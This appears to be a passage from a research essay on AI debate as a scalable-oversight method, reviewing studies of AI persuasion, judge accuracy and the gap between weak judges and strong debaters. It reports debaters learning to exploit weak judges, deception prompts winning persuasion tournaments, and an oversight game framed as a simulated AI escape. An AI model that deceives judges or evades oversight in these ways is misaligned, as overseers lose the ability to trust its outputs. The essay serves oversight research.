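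The fourth experiment measured behaviour instead of opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about elections held months after a conversation, but not about debate, where the judge gives a verdict right after reading the arguments.

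### Many claims, delivered quickly

The elite debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took under a second. In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the AI persuaders to human speed and message length. This closed the gap, which coaching the debaters had not done. The restricted AI persuaders did exactly as well as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

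The researchers think the AI won by making more claims. The restrictions cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

Listeners could barely detect inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of 0.05 (0 means no relationship) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

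The link between claims and persuasion is weaker evidence than the experiment with slower, shorter messages, since the 89% comes from 13 averages and nobody assigned persuaders a number of claims. The coaching results also complicate the link. Coached debaters matched an AI that made about twelve checkable claims per conversation, although the figures imply that they made fewer than five. Each of their claims seems to have been more persuasive, perhaps because they chose better ones.

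*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports earlier experiments with 76,977 people that point in the same direction. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the restricted AI's persuasive effect by about 7.5 points. The actual drop was 4.2, so each extra claim probably adds less as the number of claims grows. Asking models to provide information made them 27% more persuasive than just asking them to persuade. Asking them to appeal to the listener's moral values made them less persuasive than just asking them to persuade. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

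### The narrow range of human skill

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in their first two experiments, 318 estimates in all. The highest was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. The standard deviation among persuaders within each group was only about 0.7 points, so the average elite debater was about eight standard deviations below the AI.

That figure exaggerates how alike people are. Each debater held only about 18 conversations, too few to measure individual skill well, so the statistical method pulled every estimate towards the group's average. Group averages ranged from 4.7 to 9.7 points, a slightly wider gap than the one between the coached debaters and the AI. Live typing may also have narrowed the differences between debaters, since the platform did not allow pasting. A lawyer with months to prepare a long brief does not have this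 constraint, so differences between lawyers could be larger.

Still, the AI was outside the range of persuasive skill that can be studied in humans. Research on good and bad lawyers measures how verdicts change within that range, where two very different judges could look the same. Suppose one judge follows the earlier toy model with a truth advantage of 1, and another follows the same model with the advocate gap g replaced by tanh(g). This function is nearly linear for small gaps and levels off at 1, so extra persuasion eventually stops working on the second judge.

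| Advocate gap | Judge in the toy model | Judge on whom persuasion levels off |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side stronger by 0.5 | 82% correct | 81% correct |
| Dishonest side stronger by 0.5 | 62% correct | 63% correct |
| Dishonest side stronger by 4 | 5% correct | 50% correct |

No realistic court study could tell these judges apart, because their accuracy differs by only about one percentage point over the range of persuasiveness it would observe. Against a far more persuasive liar, one judge is right about half the time and the other is almost always wrong. Projecting from lawyers to AI debaters therefore means choosing between accuracy curves like these without evidence.

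Gaps between AI systems may also be larger than gaps between people. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, five times the standard deviation among people in the same group. The two versions were apparently the same size but had different later training.

The persuader in each of these experiments had no opponent and could leave out whatever hurt its case. The policy questions had no single right answer, and participants earned nothing for reaching a sound view. The results show that AI can be more persuasive in text than any person tested, but they do not show how a debate between two such systems would affect a judge's accuracy.

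### Persuasive debaters and accurate judges

Khan and colleagues did use opposing debaters and questions with known answers, and found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. As in Michael and colleagues' experiment, the debaters could read a story that the judge could not, and software checked their quotations. The judge was told to trust only quotations that matched the story exactly.

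To produce debaters of different strengths, the researchers improved the arguments of four language models by choosing the most persuasive of several drafts (best-of-N), by rewriting after criticism, or by both. The model that chose the drafts had not seen the story either and had no answer key, so the procedure did not directly reward truth. These results came from the strongest debaters and consultants, which used GPT-4 Turbo and chose from 16 drafts.

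| Format | Accuracy of AI judge | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Accuracy rose with persuasiveness in debate, where the debaters improved more at defending correct answers than wrong ones, but fell in consultancy, where the consultants improved mostly at defending wrong answers. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at defending the truth and poor at defending falsehoods, so the wrong side had more room to improve with practice. It had just as much room to improve in debate, but there its opponent answered with equally improved arguments.

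Some of the damage in consultancy arose because the AI judge accepted the consultant's answers too readily. One of the researchers on Michael and colleagues' experiment points out in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that this judge accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. Since its accuracy was 54%, it must have accepted roughly 94% of correct answers and 86% of wrong ones. A more persuasive consultant therefore had little room to win more often when right, but more room when wrong. The result for debate doesn't depend on this flaw, because accuracy also rose in Arnesen, Rein and Michael's self-play training, which used a better-calibrated judge.

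Accuracy depended heavily on verified quotations. When Khan and colleagues removed them and left only arguments, accuracy fell in both formats, because the expert defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. When they allowed only quotations, accuracy was higher than with quotations and arguments together. The debaters' arguments therefore helped the liar more than the truth-teller, but the quotations more than offset this. Khan and colleagues warn that without checked evidence, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer is right.

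The hidden story also made the test easier in one respect. The test used questions that careful readers had already answered correctly without difficulty, so the honest debater nearly always had a decisive passage available. In a dispute about economic policy, there may be no such passage.

Khan and colleagues also restricted length. They asked for about 100 words per speech and threw out any below 70 or above 150, because their AI judge preferred longer arguments even when they were worse. In a small tournament, debaters' ratings rose as their target length increased from 100 words to 200 and then 300. The length limit makes their finding easier to reconcile with Hackenburg and colleagues'. The AI that beat the elite debaters won by writing more, which Khan and colleagues' rules prevented. The best remaining way for their debaters to become more persuasive was often to find a longer, genuine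 quotation.

### Selecting for persuasion over many generations

Picking the best of 16 drafts optimizes only mildly for persuasion, and Khan and colleagues' strongest model gained nothing more when it chose from 32. Self-play training optimizes for it more strongly. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) kept the models unchanged and evolved their instructions instead.

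The researchers began with 35 prompts in seven families, including rational argument, emotional appeal and deception. One deception prompt was simply "You invent data". Debaters using these prompts competed over hidden stories in front of an AI judge. After each tournament, the researchers discarded the worse half of each family and had a model write variations on the remaining prompts. They repeated this process for 20 generations.

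The prompts that won more debates also led to more accurate verdicts, with a correlation of 0.89 in the case the researchers plot. That figure somewhat overstates the link between persuasiveness and accuracy. It comes from ten questions, and one of the seven families consisted of prompts deliberately bred to stay bad. Comparing competent debaters with inept ones will produce a correlation even if the best liars and the best truth-tellers are equally good at winning.

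Reedi and colleagues' comparison of goals is more informative. They ran the same tournament but rewarded pairs of debaters for bringing the judge to the correct answer. On new questions, prompts selected for persuasion often did as well as or better than prompts selected for truth. Their advantage was clearest when the researchers selected prompts using very few questions, sometimes only three, and the truth-selected prompts fitted those questions too closely. With 100 questions and a medium-sized model, selecting for truth came out slightly ahead. A developer who has many questions with reliable answers therefore has little reason to reward persuasion over truth.

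In the run that Reedi and colleagues show in detail, rational argument led for most of the 20 generations, and deception overtook it in the last two. Two generations of one run can't establish a trend, but this is the pattern to expect if honest improvements are easier to find at first and dishonest ones eventually persuade more. They advise against using persuasion as the only goal, because it can reward deception.

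### Whether equal persuaders cancel out

If two debaters are equally persuasive, even far beyond any person, their persuasiveness might cancel out, so that the outcome depends on which side is right. In Katz's model of litigation, doubling both sides' efforts doesn't change the outcome. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy even improved as both debaters became more persuasive.

There is also evidence that a second AI can undo the first one's persuasion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false. When the AI was a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points after it argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 after it argued against. The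 difference in size was not statistically significant, so being right gave a lone persuader no detectable advantage on average. When another copy of the AI then corrected the false claims for the people the first had misled, their belief dropped by 19.2 points, to below where it had started.

Correcting the first AI was much easier than an honest debater's job. The correction came last, the first AI couldn't reply, and the researchers had told participants that it had misled them. A debate judge doesn't know which side is honest and hears each side accuse the other of lying.

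Even debaters who are equal on average will not be equal in every debate. One of them may happen to use an example that the judge finds especially persuasive. In the toy model, random advantages like this do little harm when they are small but a great deal when they are large. If more persuasive debaters have larger random advantages, accuracy could fall even while each debater still wins half the time. Repeating a debate and averaging the verdicts would reduce this problem, but only if the advantages vary between runs.

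Volume creates a different problem, because the two debaters' claims add up instead of cancelling out. Suppose one claim is decisive and the judge has time to check five, chosen at random. The chance of checking the decisive claim is 21% if each side makes 12 claims and 7% if each makes 37. The honest debater can tell the judge which claim to check, but the dishonest debater can just as confidently direct the judge to a different one.

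Checking individual claims has limits too. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue using only accurate information, fewer than 6% of its claims for the conspiracy theories were clearly false. The model still raised belief by 4.6 points when assigned to argue for the theories, and lowered it by 11.0 when assigned to argue against them. The instruction helped the truth considerably, partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory it was meant to defend. A persuader can also mislead with true statements by leaving out their context, and a tool that only confirms the exact words of a quotation would not catch this.

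Some models are more persuasive on one side than the other. When Costello and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to promote a conspiracy theory, the model mostly argued against the theory, and belief in it fell by 14 points. A debate between two copies of such a model would look very safe, because the copy assigned the false answer would keep abandoning it. That safety would last only as long as training preserved this tendency.

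The closest to a direct test is Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment with two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and lay judges. Earlier and later versions of Opus were among the models that had out-persuaded the experts. The debates were about scientific and technological developments, with no hidden text, no quotation tool and at most 100 words per speech. The judges still became more accurate, even though both debaters were very persuasive. But their final accuracy of 57.6% is far below the 88% that human judges reached in Khan and colleagues' debates. Part of the difference may come from the checked quotations in Khan's debates, and part from the choice of judges in Carro's, about half of whom started out with a false belief about the topic.

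On this evidence, equally persuasive debaters probably stop each other from winning by persuasion alone, at least when the rules keep their arguments short. The debater defending the truth still has an advantage, which seems to be large when the judge can rely on evidence that neither side controls and small when the judge has only the debaters' word.

### Limits on length, time and inflammatory evidence

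Courts restrict what opposing lawyers may do, rather than relying on them to cancel each other out. In the American federal courts of appeals, a party's main brief may generally have at most 13,000 words. The Supreme Court usually gives each side half an hour to speak. Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a trial judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion, wasted time or needless repetition substantially outweighs its value.

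Limits on length should carry over to AI debate better than most lessons from court, because they counter a mechanism that AI debaters share with lawyers and have in a more extreme form. The experiment with slower, shorter messages is direct evidence that such limits can reduce an AI's persuasiveness to the level of skilled people, though it restricted speed and length together and so can't show how much each contributed. When a judge reads a finished transcript at leisure, the AI's writing speed doesn't matter, so of the two, only length is left to control.

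Rules against inflammatory evidence may be less useful. A trial judge can keep a gruesome photograph from the jury because the judge recognises it as inflammatory. The AI persuaders won mostly by making many ordinary factual claims, some of them false, and their appeals to emotion and values did not set them apart. A filter for emotional language would have let most of these claims through. The part of Rule 403 about needless repetition is more relevant, but it doesn't stop a debater from making 37 different claims.

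Shorter arguments also explain less. People rated the restricted AI's arguments about 12 points weaker than the unrestricted AI's, and their own learning from it about 12 points lower. Some of that loss may be good, since people also felt they had learned from false claims. But an honest debater has to leave out real explanation too, as Kenton and colleagues found when they limited the length of their critic's responses.

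Equal word limits can even favour the liar, because a false claim is often shorter than its refutation. If a false claim takes 20 words and an adequate reply takes 60, a limit of 150 words allows seven false claims but only two replies. Limiting each side to two claims, with room to explain and answer each one, would remove the advantage of making many claims and restrict explanation less than a word limit does. The OpenAI physics debates moved in this direction by narrowing each argument to a single disputed claim. However, someone would have to decide what counts as one claim, because the limit would have to apply to the claims a debater relies on, and a skilled debater could pack several into one sentence.

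## Judges far weaker than either side

Limits on length and the number of claims make a debate easier to judge, but the judge still has to understand the claims that remain. This is rarely a severe problem in court, because a trial judge is usually the lawyers' peer. Most judges in the United States practised law first, so they recognise the usual tactics and can follow any legal argument a lawyer is likely to make. Jurors lack that training, but many of the questions they decide, such as whether a witness is lying, resemble those people face in ordinary life. The evidence about stronger and weaker lawyers therefore comes mostly from cases the judge or jurors could follow.

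The gap in ability between judge and debaters may be much larger in an AI debate than in a human one. If both debaters can write proofs that the judge can't follow, a difference in strength between them could matter more, because the judge can assess little except how convincing each one sounds. It could also matter less, because the judge can't tell that one of them is better.

### Juries and opposing experts

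The closest parallel in court is a jury deciding which of two scientists to believe. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for keeping unreliable science out of court. It added that cross-examination and contrary evidence would help protect the jury from any that got through. The case for AI debate rests on a similar hope, that someone who can't evaluate a claim alone can do so after hearing an opponent attack it.

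*Making Science Clear in Court*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a 2008 test of the Court's assumption by the psychologists Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera. Mock jurors read a trial transcript in which the defence called a scientific expert, whose research was sound in some versions and flawed in others. In some versions the prosecution also called an expert. Jurors who read those versions were more sceptical of both experts. They also convicted more often, whether the defence expert's research was sound or flawed. If an opposing expert worked as the Court hoped, jurors would have trusted flawed research less and sound research about as much as before.

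Levett and Kovera also varied whether the prosecution's expert addressed the methods behind the defence expert's research. Addressing the methods gives jurors a much better basis for judging that research, but it made no difference to the result. These jurors apparently couldn't use the better criticism, which is some evidence that a large gap between judge and advocates can hide a difference between the advocates.

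In a 2015 experiment by Jones and Kovera, however, an opposing expert did help jurors when a visual demonstration took them through the flaws in a study and explained why those flaws undermined its conclusions. Cross-examination has helped jurors notice that a study had no control group, but not that a psychological test was unreliable. Levett's *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* reports three studies of why the safeguard fails, starting from evidence that people can learn to judge research better.

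Judges and lawyers did no better than jurors when the subject was science. In one experiment, flaws in a study had no effect on whether judges would admit it as evidence. In another, 95% of lawyers said they would try to exclude a study, and they questioned its validity as often when it was sound as when it was flawed. A judge who matches the lawyers on law may be no better than a juror on statistics, so how far the judge lags behind the advocates depends on the question as well as the people.

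In Levett and Kovera's experiment, the prosecution's expert disagreed with good and bad research alike, so the mere fact of disagreement carried no information. The jurors would have needed to evaluate the criticism itself. A weak judge in AI debate is in the same position when the critic attacks every solution. Disagreement can be informative if the critic is free to agree, much as Boudreau and McCubbins's listeners learned something when two opposed experts gave the same answer.

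### Judges who can see the material

Early successes for AI debate came from experiments that used stories the judge could not read, where the debaters helped mainly by finding the right passage. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate would still help when the judge had the same material as the debaters but was less able. They used nine tasks, including mathematics, science and logic, and about five million calls to language models. The main debaters were two copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

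Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant is assigned its answer. A harder test is whether a judge does better after a debate than when answering alone. On text questions where the judge could see everything the debaters could, some judges did better after a debate and others didn't.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate, compared with answering alone |
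|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma was too weak to learn much from the debates, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had nothing to learn from copies of itself. If so, debate might work best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters. But only one of the four judges improved, and all of these models are now well out of date, so the table is more useful for forming hypotheses than for predicting how current systems behave.

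Asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict either didn't affect their accuracy or reduced it. Kenton and colleagues speculate that a weak judge's own reasoning leads it to disregard better reasoning from the debaters. If so, a weak judge should rely less on its own reasoning and more on the debaters', which would be dangerous if one of them were a skilled liar.

### A critic the judge can use

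Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal reached nearly the opposite conclusion in May 2026 with newer models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A copy of the model acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker judge saw the problem and the solution and decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, a form of consultancy, the proposer defended its solution and there was no critic.

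Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for correct solutions and another for incorrect ones. The F1 score for correct solutions combines the share of solutions the judge labels correct that really are correct with the share of all correct solutions that the judge finds. Averaging the two scores prevents a judge from scoring well by accepting everything.

| Task | Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate |
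|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | +15.7 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

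The third gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge, mainly because the judge then did better without a critic. Elasky and colleagues retested two pairings with the simpler prompt and found the same split between pairings that gained and those that didn't.

They attribute the split to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge has to treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. If the critic says that a program fails on a certain input, a good judge works through the program with that input instead of just noting the disagreement and moving on.

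In the three pairings that gained, the judge did its own checking in at least 78% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. In the other two, the judge seems to have become less careful when there was a critic. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67% to 82% of correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. These were also the only two pairings in which the critic was no better than the judge at classifying solutions. Because both the checking and the better critic were missing, the experiment can't show whether the lack of either one alone would have prevented a gain. The rule is also a hypothesis fitted to only five pairings, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

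Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often but rejected correct ones about as often as before. The opposing expert did not have this effect on Levett and Kovera's jurors. One likely reason is that the critic was free to agree. Another is that a specific input or puzzle square is easy to check, rather like the visual demonstration that helped jurors. One critique was enough, since adding rebuttals changed between 1% and 6% of verdicts in these pairings and had no measurable effect on the scores.

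The table also shows that a large judge gap isn't harmful in itself. The pairings with the two widest gaps in solving ability, 50 and 32 percentage points, both gained from debate. Gemini 3 Flash solved only an eighth of the puzzles, but it could tell whether a proposed rule fitted the examples once the critic had pointed to a mismatch. A judge who is poor at finding answers has more to gain from a debate, as long as the judge can check them well, which many of the jurors struggled to do.

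In this experiment, it is hard to tell whether the judges checked well or simply trusted critics who deserved it. In the pairings that gained, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's, as it would if the judge had just copied the critic. The high rates of checking suggest the judges did more than copy. But nobody had trained these critics to win, and they could say what they believed, so trusting them was fairly safe. The experiment doesn't show whether the same judges would resist a critic trained to discredit correct solutions.

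### Lay people and small models as judges

Lay people and small AI models responded differently to debates between strong models in a 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, which suggests that the size of the gap in ability between judges and debaters is not all that matters. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules). The table gives accuracy before and after the debate, for AI judges that had no instructions about what to believe.

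| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for lay people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. The larger AI models already had most of the facts right, so they had less room to improve than the lay judges, about half of whom started with a false belief about the topic. Even Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell, was right far more often than people were. People learned more from the debates, but that does not mean they are better judges than AI models.

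Gemma's result is more worrying because it had room to improve, but its accuracy fell 25 points, to close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters. Sonnet may have been too close to the debaters in ability to benefit, and Gemma too far below them. Lay people don't fit this explanation well, because they were presumably the furthest below the debaters. People also differ from small language models in ways that "weaker than the debaters" doesn't capture. For example, a person reading about mirror life may know nothing about biochemistry but still notice when a debater avoids a question.

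An earlier experiment doesn't show the same contrast between people and AI. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), copies of GPT-4o debated claims about COVID-19 before 68 people, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream science on the subject. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. AI judges did about as well as people after debates, with 69.8%, and reached 78.5% when the researchers gave them the background and beliefs of particular human participants. Unlike Carro and colleagues' debaters, the debaters in this experiment had reference sources to cite.

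Groups of people did better than individuals. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Individual verdicts were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 74.0% of the time when the judge's confidence was at least 75 out of 100. A developer could therefore discard low-confidence verdicts, at least until training taught the debaters to make judges confident.

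### Judges who defer

A weak judge can also appear to do well without judging anything. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed an experiment in which people and a language model together answered difficult questions better than either did alone. On factual questions, people were more often right when they exchanged fewer messages with the model. This suggests a simple strategy of answering the question yourself if you know the answer and accepting the model's answer otherwise. This raises scores but provides no oversight on the questions that need it, which become nearly all questions as models improve.

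In an experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 answered 75% of questions correctly on its own. People who could consult it were right 69% of the time. Those who also saw an argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, so they would have done at least as well by always agreeing with the model. In a longer experiment, participants checked a GPT-4 model's claims online and became more confident in its answers, even when those answers were wrong.

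A judge can't simply defer to two debaters who disagree, which is an advantage of debate over consultancy. But a judge who can't evaluate the arguments may still defer to whichever debater seems more expert, and this favors a dishonest debater who is stronger than its opponent.

### Measuring the judge gap with Elo ratings

None of these experiments measures the judge gap on a common scale. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tried to provide one by treating oversight as a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and an opponent, called Houdini, who tries to escape oversight. In debate, the judge is the Guard and the two debaters together are Houdini, who wins if the judge picks the wrong answer.

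Each model received one Elo rating as Guard and another as Houdini, chosen to fit the results of games between every pair of models:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

E_G is the Guard's rating and E_H is Houdini's. If the ratings are equal, the Guard has a 50% chance of winning, and if its rating is 400 points lower, it has a 1 in 11 chance. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

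In debates on questions designed to catch out models that repeat common misconceptions, more capable judges had higher ratings, but more capable debaters did not. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, and a fourth showed little change for either role. Using a weaker judge lowered accuracy, while using stronger debaters on both sides left it roughly unchanged, although both changes widen the gap between judge and debaters. If that holds more generally, the judge's ability matters more than the size of the gap.

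Engels and colleagues used the ratings to predict how well oversight would work across larger differences in general ability. They assumed a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next, and they chose the number of links that worked best. The predicted success rate falls as the total difference grows. At 400 points, it is 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for a party game about finding a hidden traitor, 10.0% for spotting sabotaged code and 9.4% for a simulated escape by an AI.

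Debate looks far better than the other games only because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the others. A success rate of 51.7% means that debate gives the judge almost no help. The prediction also goes beyond the data, since the weakest and strongest models in the experiments were 274 points apart on the general scale and nobody has observed a 400-point gap in this setting. With only 20 questions from each set, the lines that Engels and colleagues extended to make the prediction are uncertain too.

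Both debaters in each of these games were the same model, so the experiment shows what happens when the gap in ability between judge and debaters grows while the debaters stay equal. The same is true of the experiments by Carro and colleagues and by Elasky and colleagues. None of them can show whether a gap between the debaters matters more or less when the judge is weaker.

### How the two gaps could interact

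A small change to the toy model shows what such an experiment would need to measure:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(at + bg))

The truth advantage t and the advocate gap g are as before, and a and b are the weights a particular judge gives to t and g. The table sets t to 1 and compares an able judge with three weak ones.

| Judge | a | b | Equal debaters | Honest side stronger by 1 | Liar stronger by 1 |
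|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 1 | 1 | 73% | 88% | 50% |
| Weak, misses most differences | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 73% | 50% |
| Weak, notices strength as well as before | 0.5 | 1 | 62% | 82% | 38% |
| Weak, easily impressed | 0.5 | 2 | 62% | 92% | 18% |

All three weak judges are right 62% of the time when the debaters are equal, so no one can tell them apart by testing them with equal debaters. When the lying debater is stronger, one judge is still right at least 50% of the time, but another is right less than 20% of the time. A developer who tested the judge only on debates between copies of one model would have no warning of this failure.

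Most of the direct evidence suggests that b falls as judges get weaker. Khan and colleagues found that stronger judges separated good debaters from bad ones more sharply. In a 2024 experiment, Kenton and colleagues rated five debaters of different strengths, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge and then the weaker Gemini 1.0 Pro. The results were broadly similar, but the weakest debater, Gemma 7B, did relatively better with the weaker judge. Levett and Kovera's jurors also fit this pattern, since they got no more from an expert who addressed the research methods than from one who didn't.

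Anthropic's 2023 experiment is evidence on the other side, because training the judge made its verdicts less sensitive to the advocate gap.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, come closest to putting unequal advocates before very weak judges. They had pairs of strong models answer expert-level multiple-choice questions, and kept 620 on which the two disagreed and one was right. Each model then defended its own answer. A judge who always sided with the more accurate model would have scored about 65%, but the two judges, GPT-4o mini and Gemma-3-4B, averaged 49%.

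Gemma and GPT-4o mini failed in different ways. Across six combinations of question set and debaters, Gemma's accuracy stayed between 41% and 52%, which is consistent with a judge that barely responded to the arguments. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 33% to 69%. It did worst on the hardest questions, which came from Humanity's Last Exam, scoring 35% with one pair of debaters and 33% with the other. It scored 58% and 51% when it saw the same models' arguments without any exchange between them. Unless it often chose an answer that neither model had proposed, it must have found the wrong side more convincing in the debates.

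Jiang and colleagues assume in their theory that a judge with no ability picks between two answers at random. If so, a stronger debater arguing for the wrong answer could not push that judge's accuracy below about 50%. GPT-4o mini's results suggest that some weak judges do worse than that. The comparison has serious limits, however. The two judges were about equally bad at answering the questions alone, so ability may have little to do with why they behaved differently. The stronger debater also argued for the right answer more often than not, and nobody varied the size of the gap.

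Jiang and colleagues' remedy is to stop the debate and have the models resolve their disagreement together. This raised average accuracy to 62%, but the judge accepted the models' agreed answer more than 99% of the time, so it did very little judging. They acknowledge that the method assumes reasonably honest models. Stronger judges did slightly better with a debate.

### Better reasoning and better presentation

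These findings conflict less if an advocate's strength has two parts, finding good arguments and presenting them well. A judge needs some understanding of the subject to recognise a better argument, but much less to notice that one side writes more fluently, sounds more certain or makes more claims. Differences in reasoning should therefore matter less as judges get weaker, while presentation should matter more, at least in relative terms.

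Suppose that a liar is better than the honest debater by 1 at presentation and worse by 1 at reasoning. An able judge might give a weight of 1 to the truth advantage, 1 to reasoning and 0.5 to presentation, and would be right 82% of the time. A weak judge with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 1 would be right 44% of the time. The debaters are the same, and only the judge has changed. (These weights are invented, like the others in the toy model.)

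Khan's and Kenton's debaters differed in both reasoning and writing, since a more capable model usually does both better. If they differed more in reasoning than in writing, a weaker judge would see less difference between them overall. Training a judge on debates with known answers, as Anthropic did, would teach it to discount presentation that doesn't correlate with correct answers. This explanation fits both results, though neither experiment was designed to test it.

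Under this explanation, a judge much weaker than the debaters is more dangerous in training than in a single debate. Two copies of a model may start out equally good at presentation, but training rewards each for whatever moves the judge. When Kenton and colleagues deliberately weakened the judge in their 2026 training experiment, both debaters learned to exploit the weaker judge. A judge who can't evaluate reasoning gives debaters little incentive to improve it, so they may most quickly develop the skills this judge is worst at discounting.

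Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that a judge has much less need to rely on presentation when the critic's objection comes down to something the judge can check, such as one input or one square of a grid. The judge gap for that small question may be close to zero even if it is enormous for the whole solution. This doesn't work for Barnes and Christiano's obfuscated arguments, because neither debater can find the step that needs checking.

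### A test that crosses both gaps

To find out whether a gap between advocates does more harm when the judge is weak, researchers would have to vary both that gap and the gap between the judge and the advocates in the same experiment. A suitable design has four steps.

1. Generate debates on questions with known answers, and give the correct side to the stronger debater in half of them.
2. Make some debaters stronger at reasoning, by allowing them more time to think, and others stronger at presentation, by rewriting their finished arguments without changing the content.
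3. Show the same transcripts to judges of several different abilities.
4. For each judge, compare accuracy when the honest side is stronger with accuracy when the liar is stronger.

Using the same transcripts ensures that only the judge changes. The researchers would also need to confirm the debaters' strengths without relying on the verdicts of the judges under test. Otherwise, unequal debaters would look equal whenever a judge couldn't see the difference between them.

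The comparison should use log-odds instead of percentage points. In the table of weak judges, the able judge's accuracy differs by 38 points depending on which side is stronger. The difference is 44 points for the weak judge who notices strength as well as the able judge does, although b is 1 for both. The extra six points arise only because the curve is steepest near 50%. In log-odds, the difference is 2b for every judge, which is 2 for both the able judge and this weak one, 1 for the judge who misses most differences in strength, and 4 for the easily impressed judge.

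By the standard formula, about 180 verdicts in each of four conditions would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the able judge and the weak judge who misses most differences. Collecting these verdicts would be cheap with AI judges and affordable with human ones, since Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for their experiments. Human judges would be worth paying for because small models and lay people reacted so differently to Claude's debates that a result for one would be weak evidence about the other.
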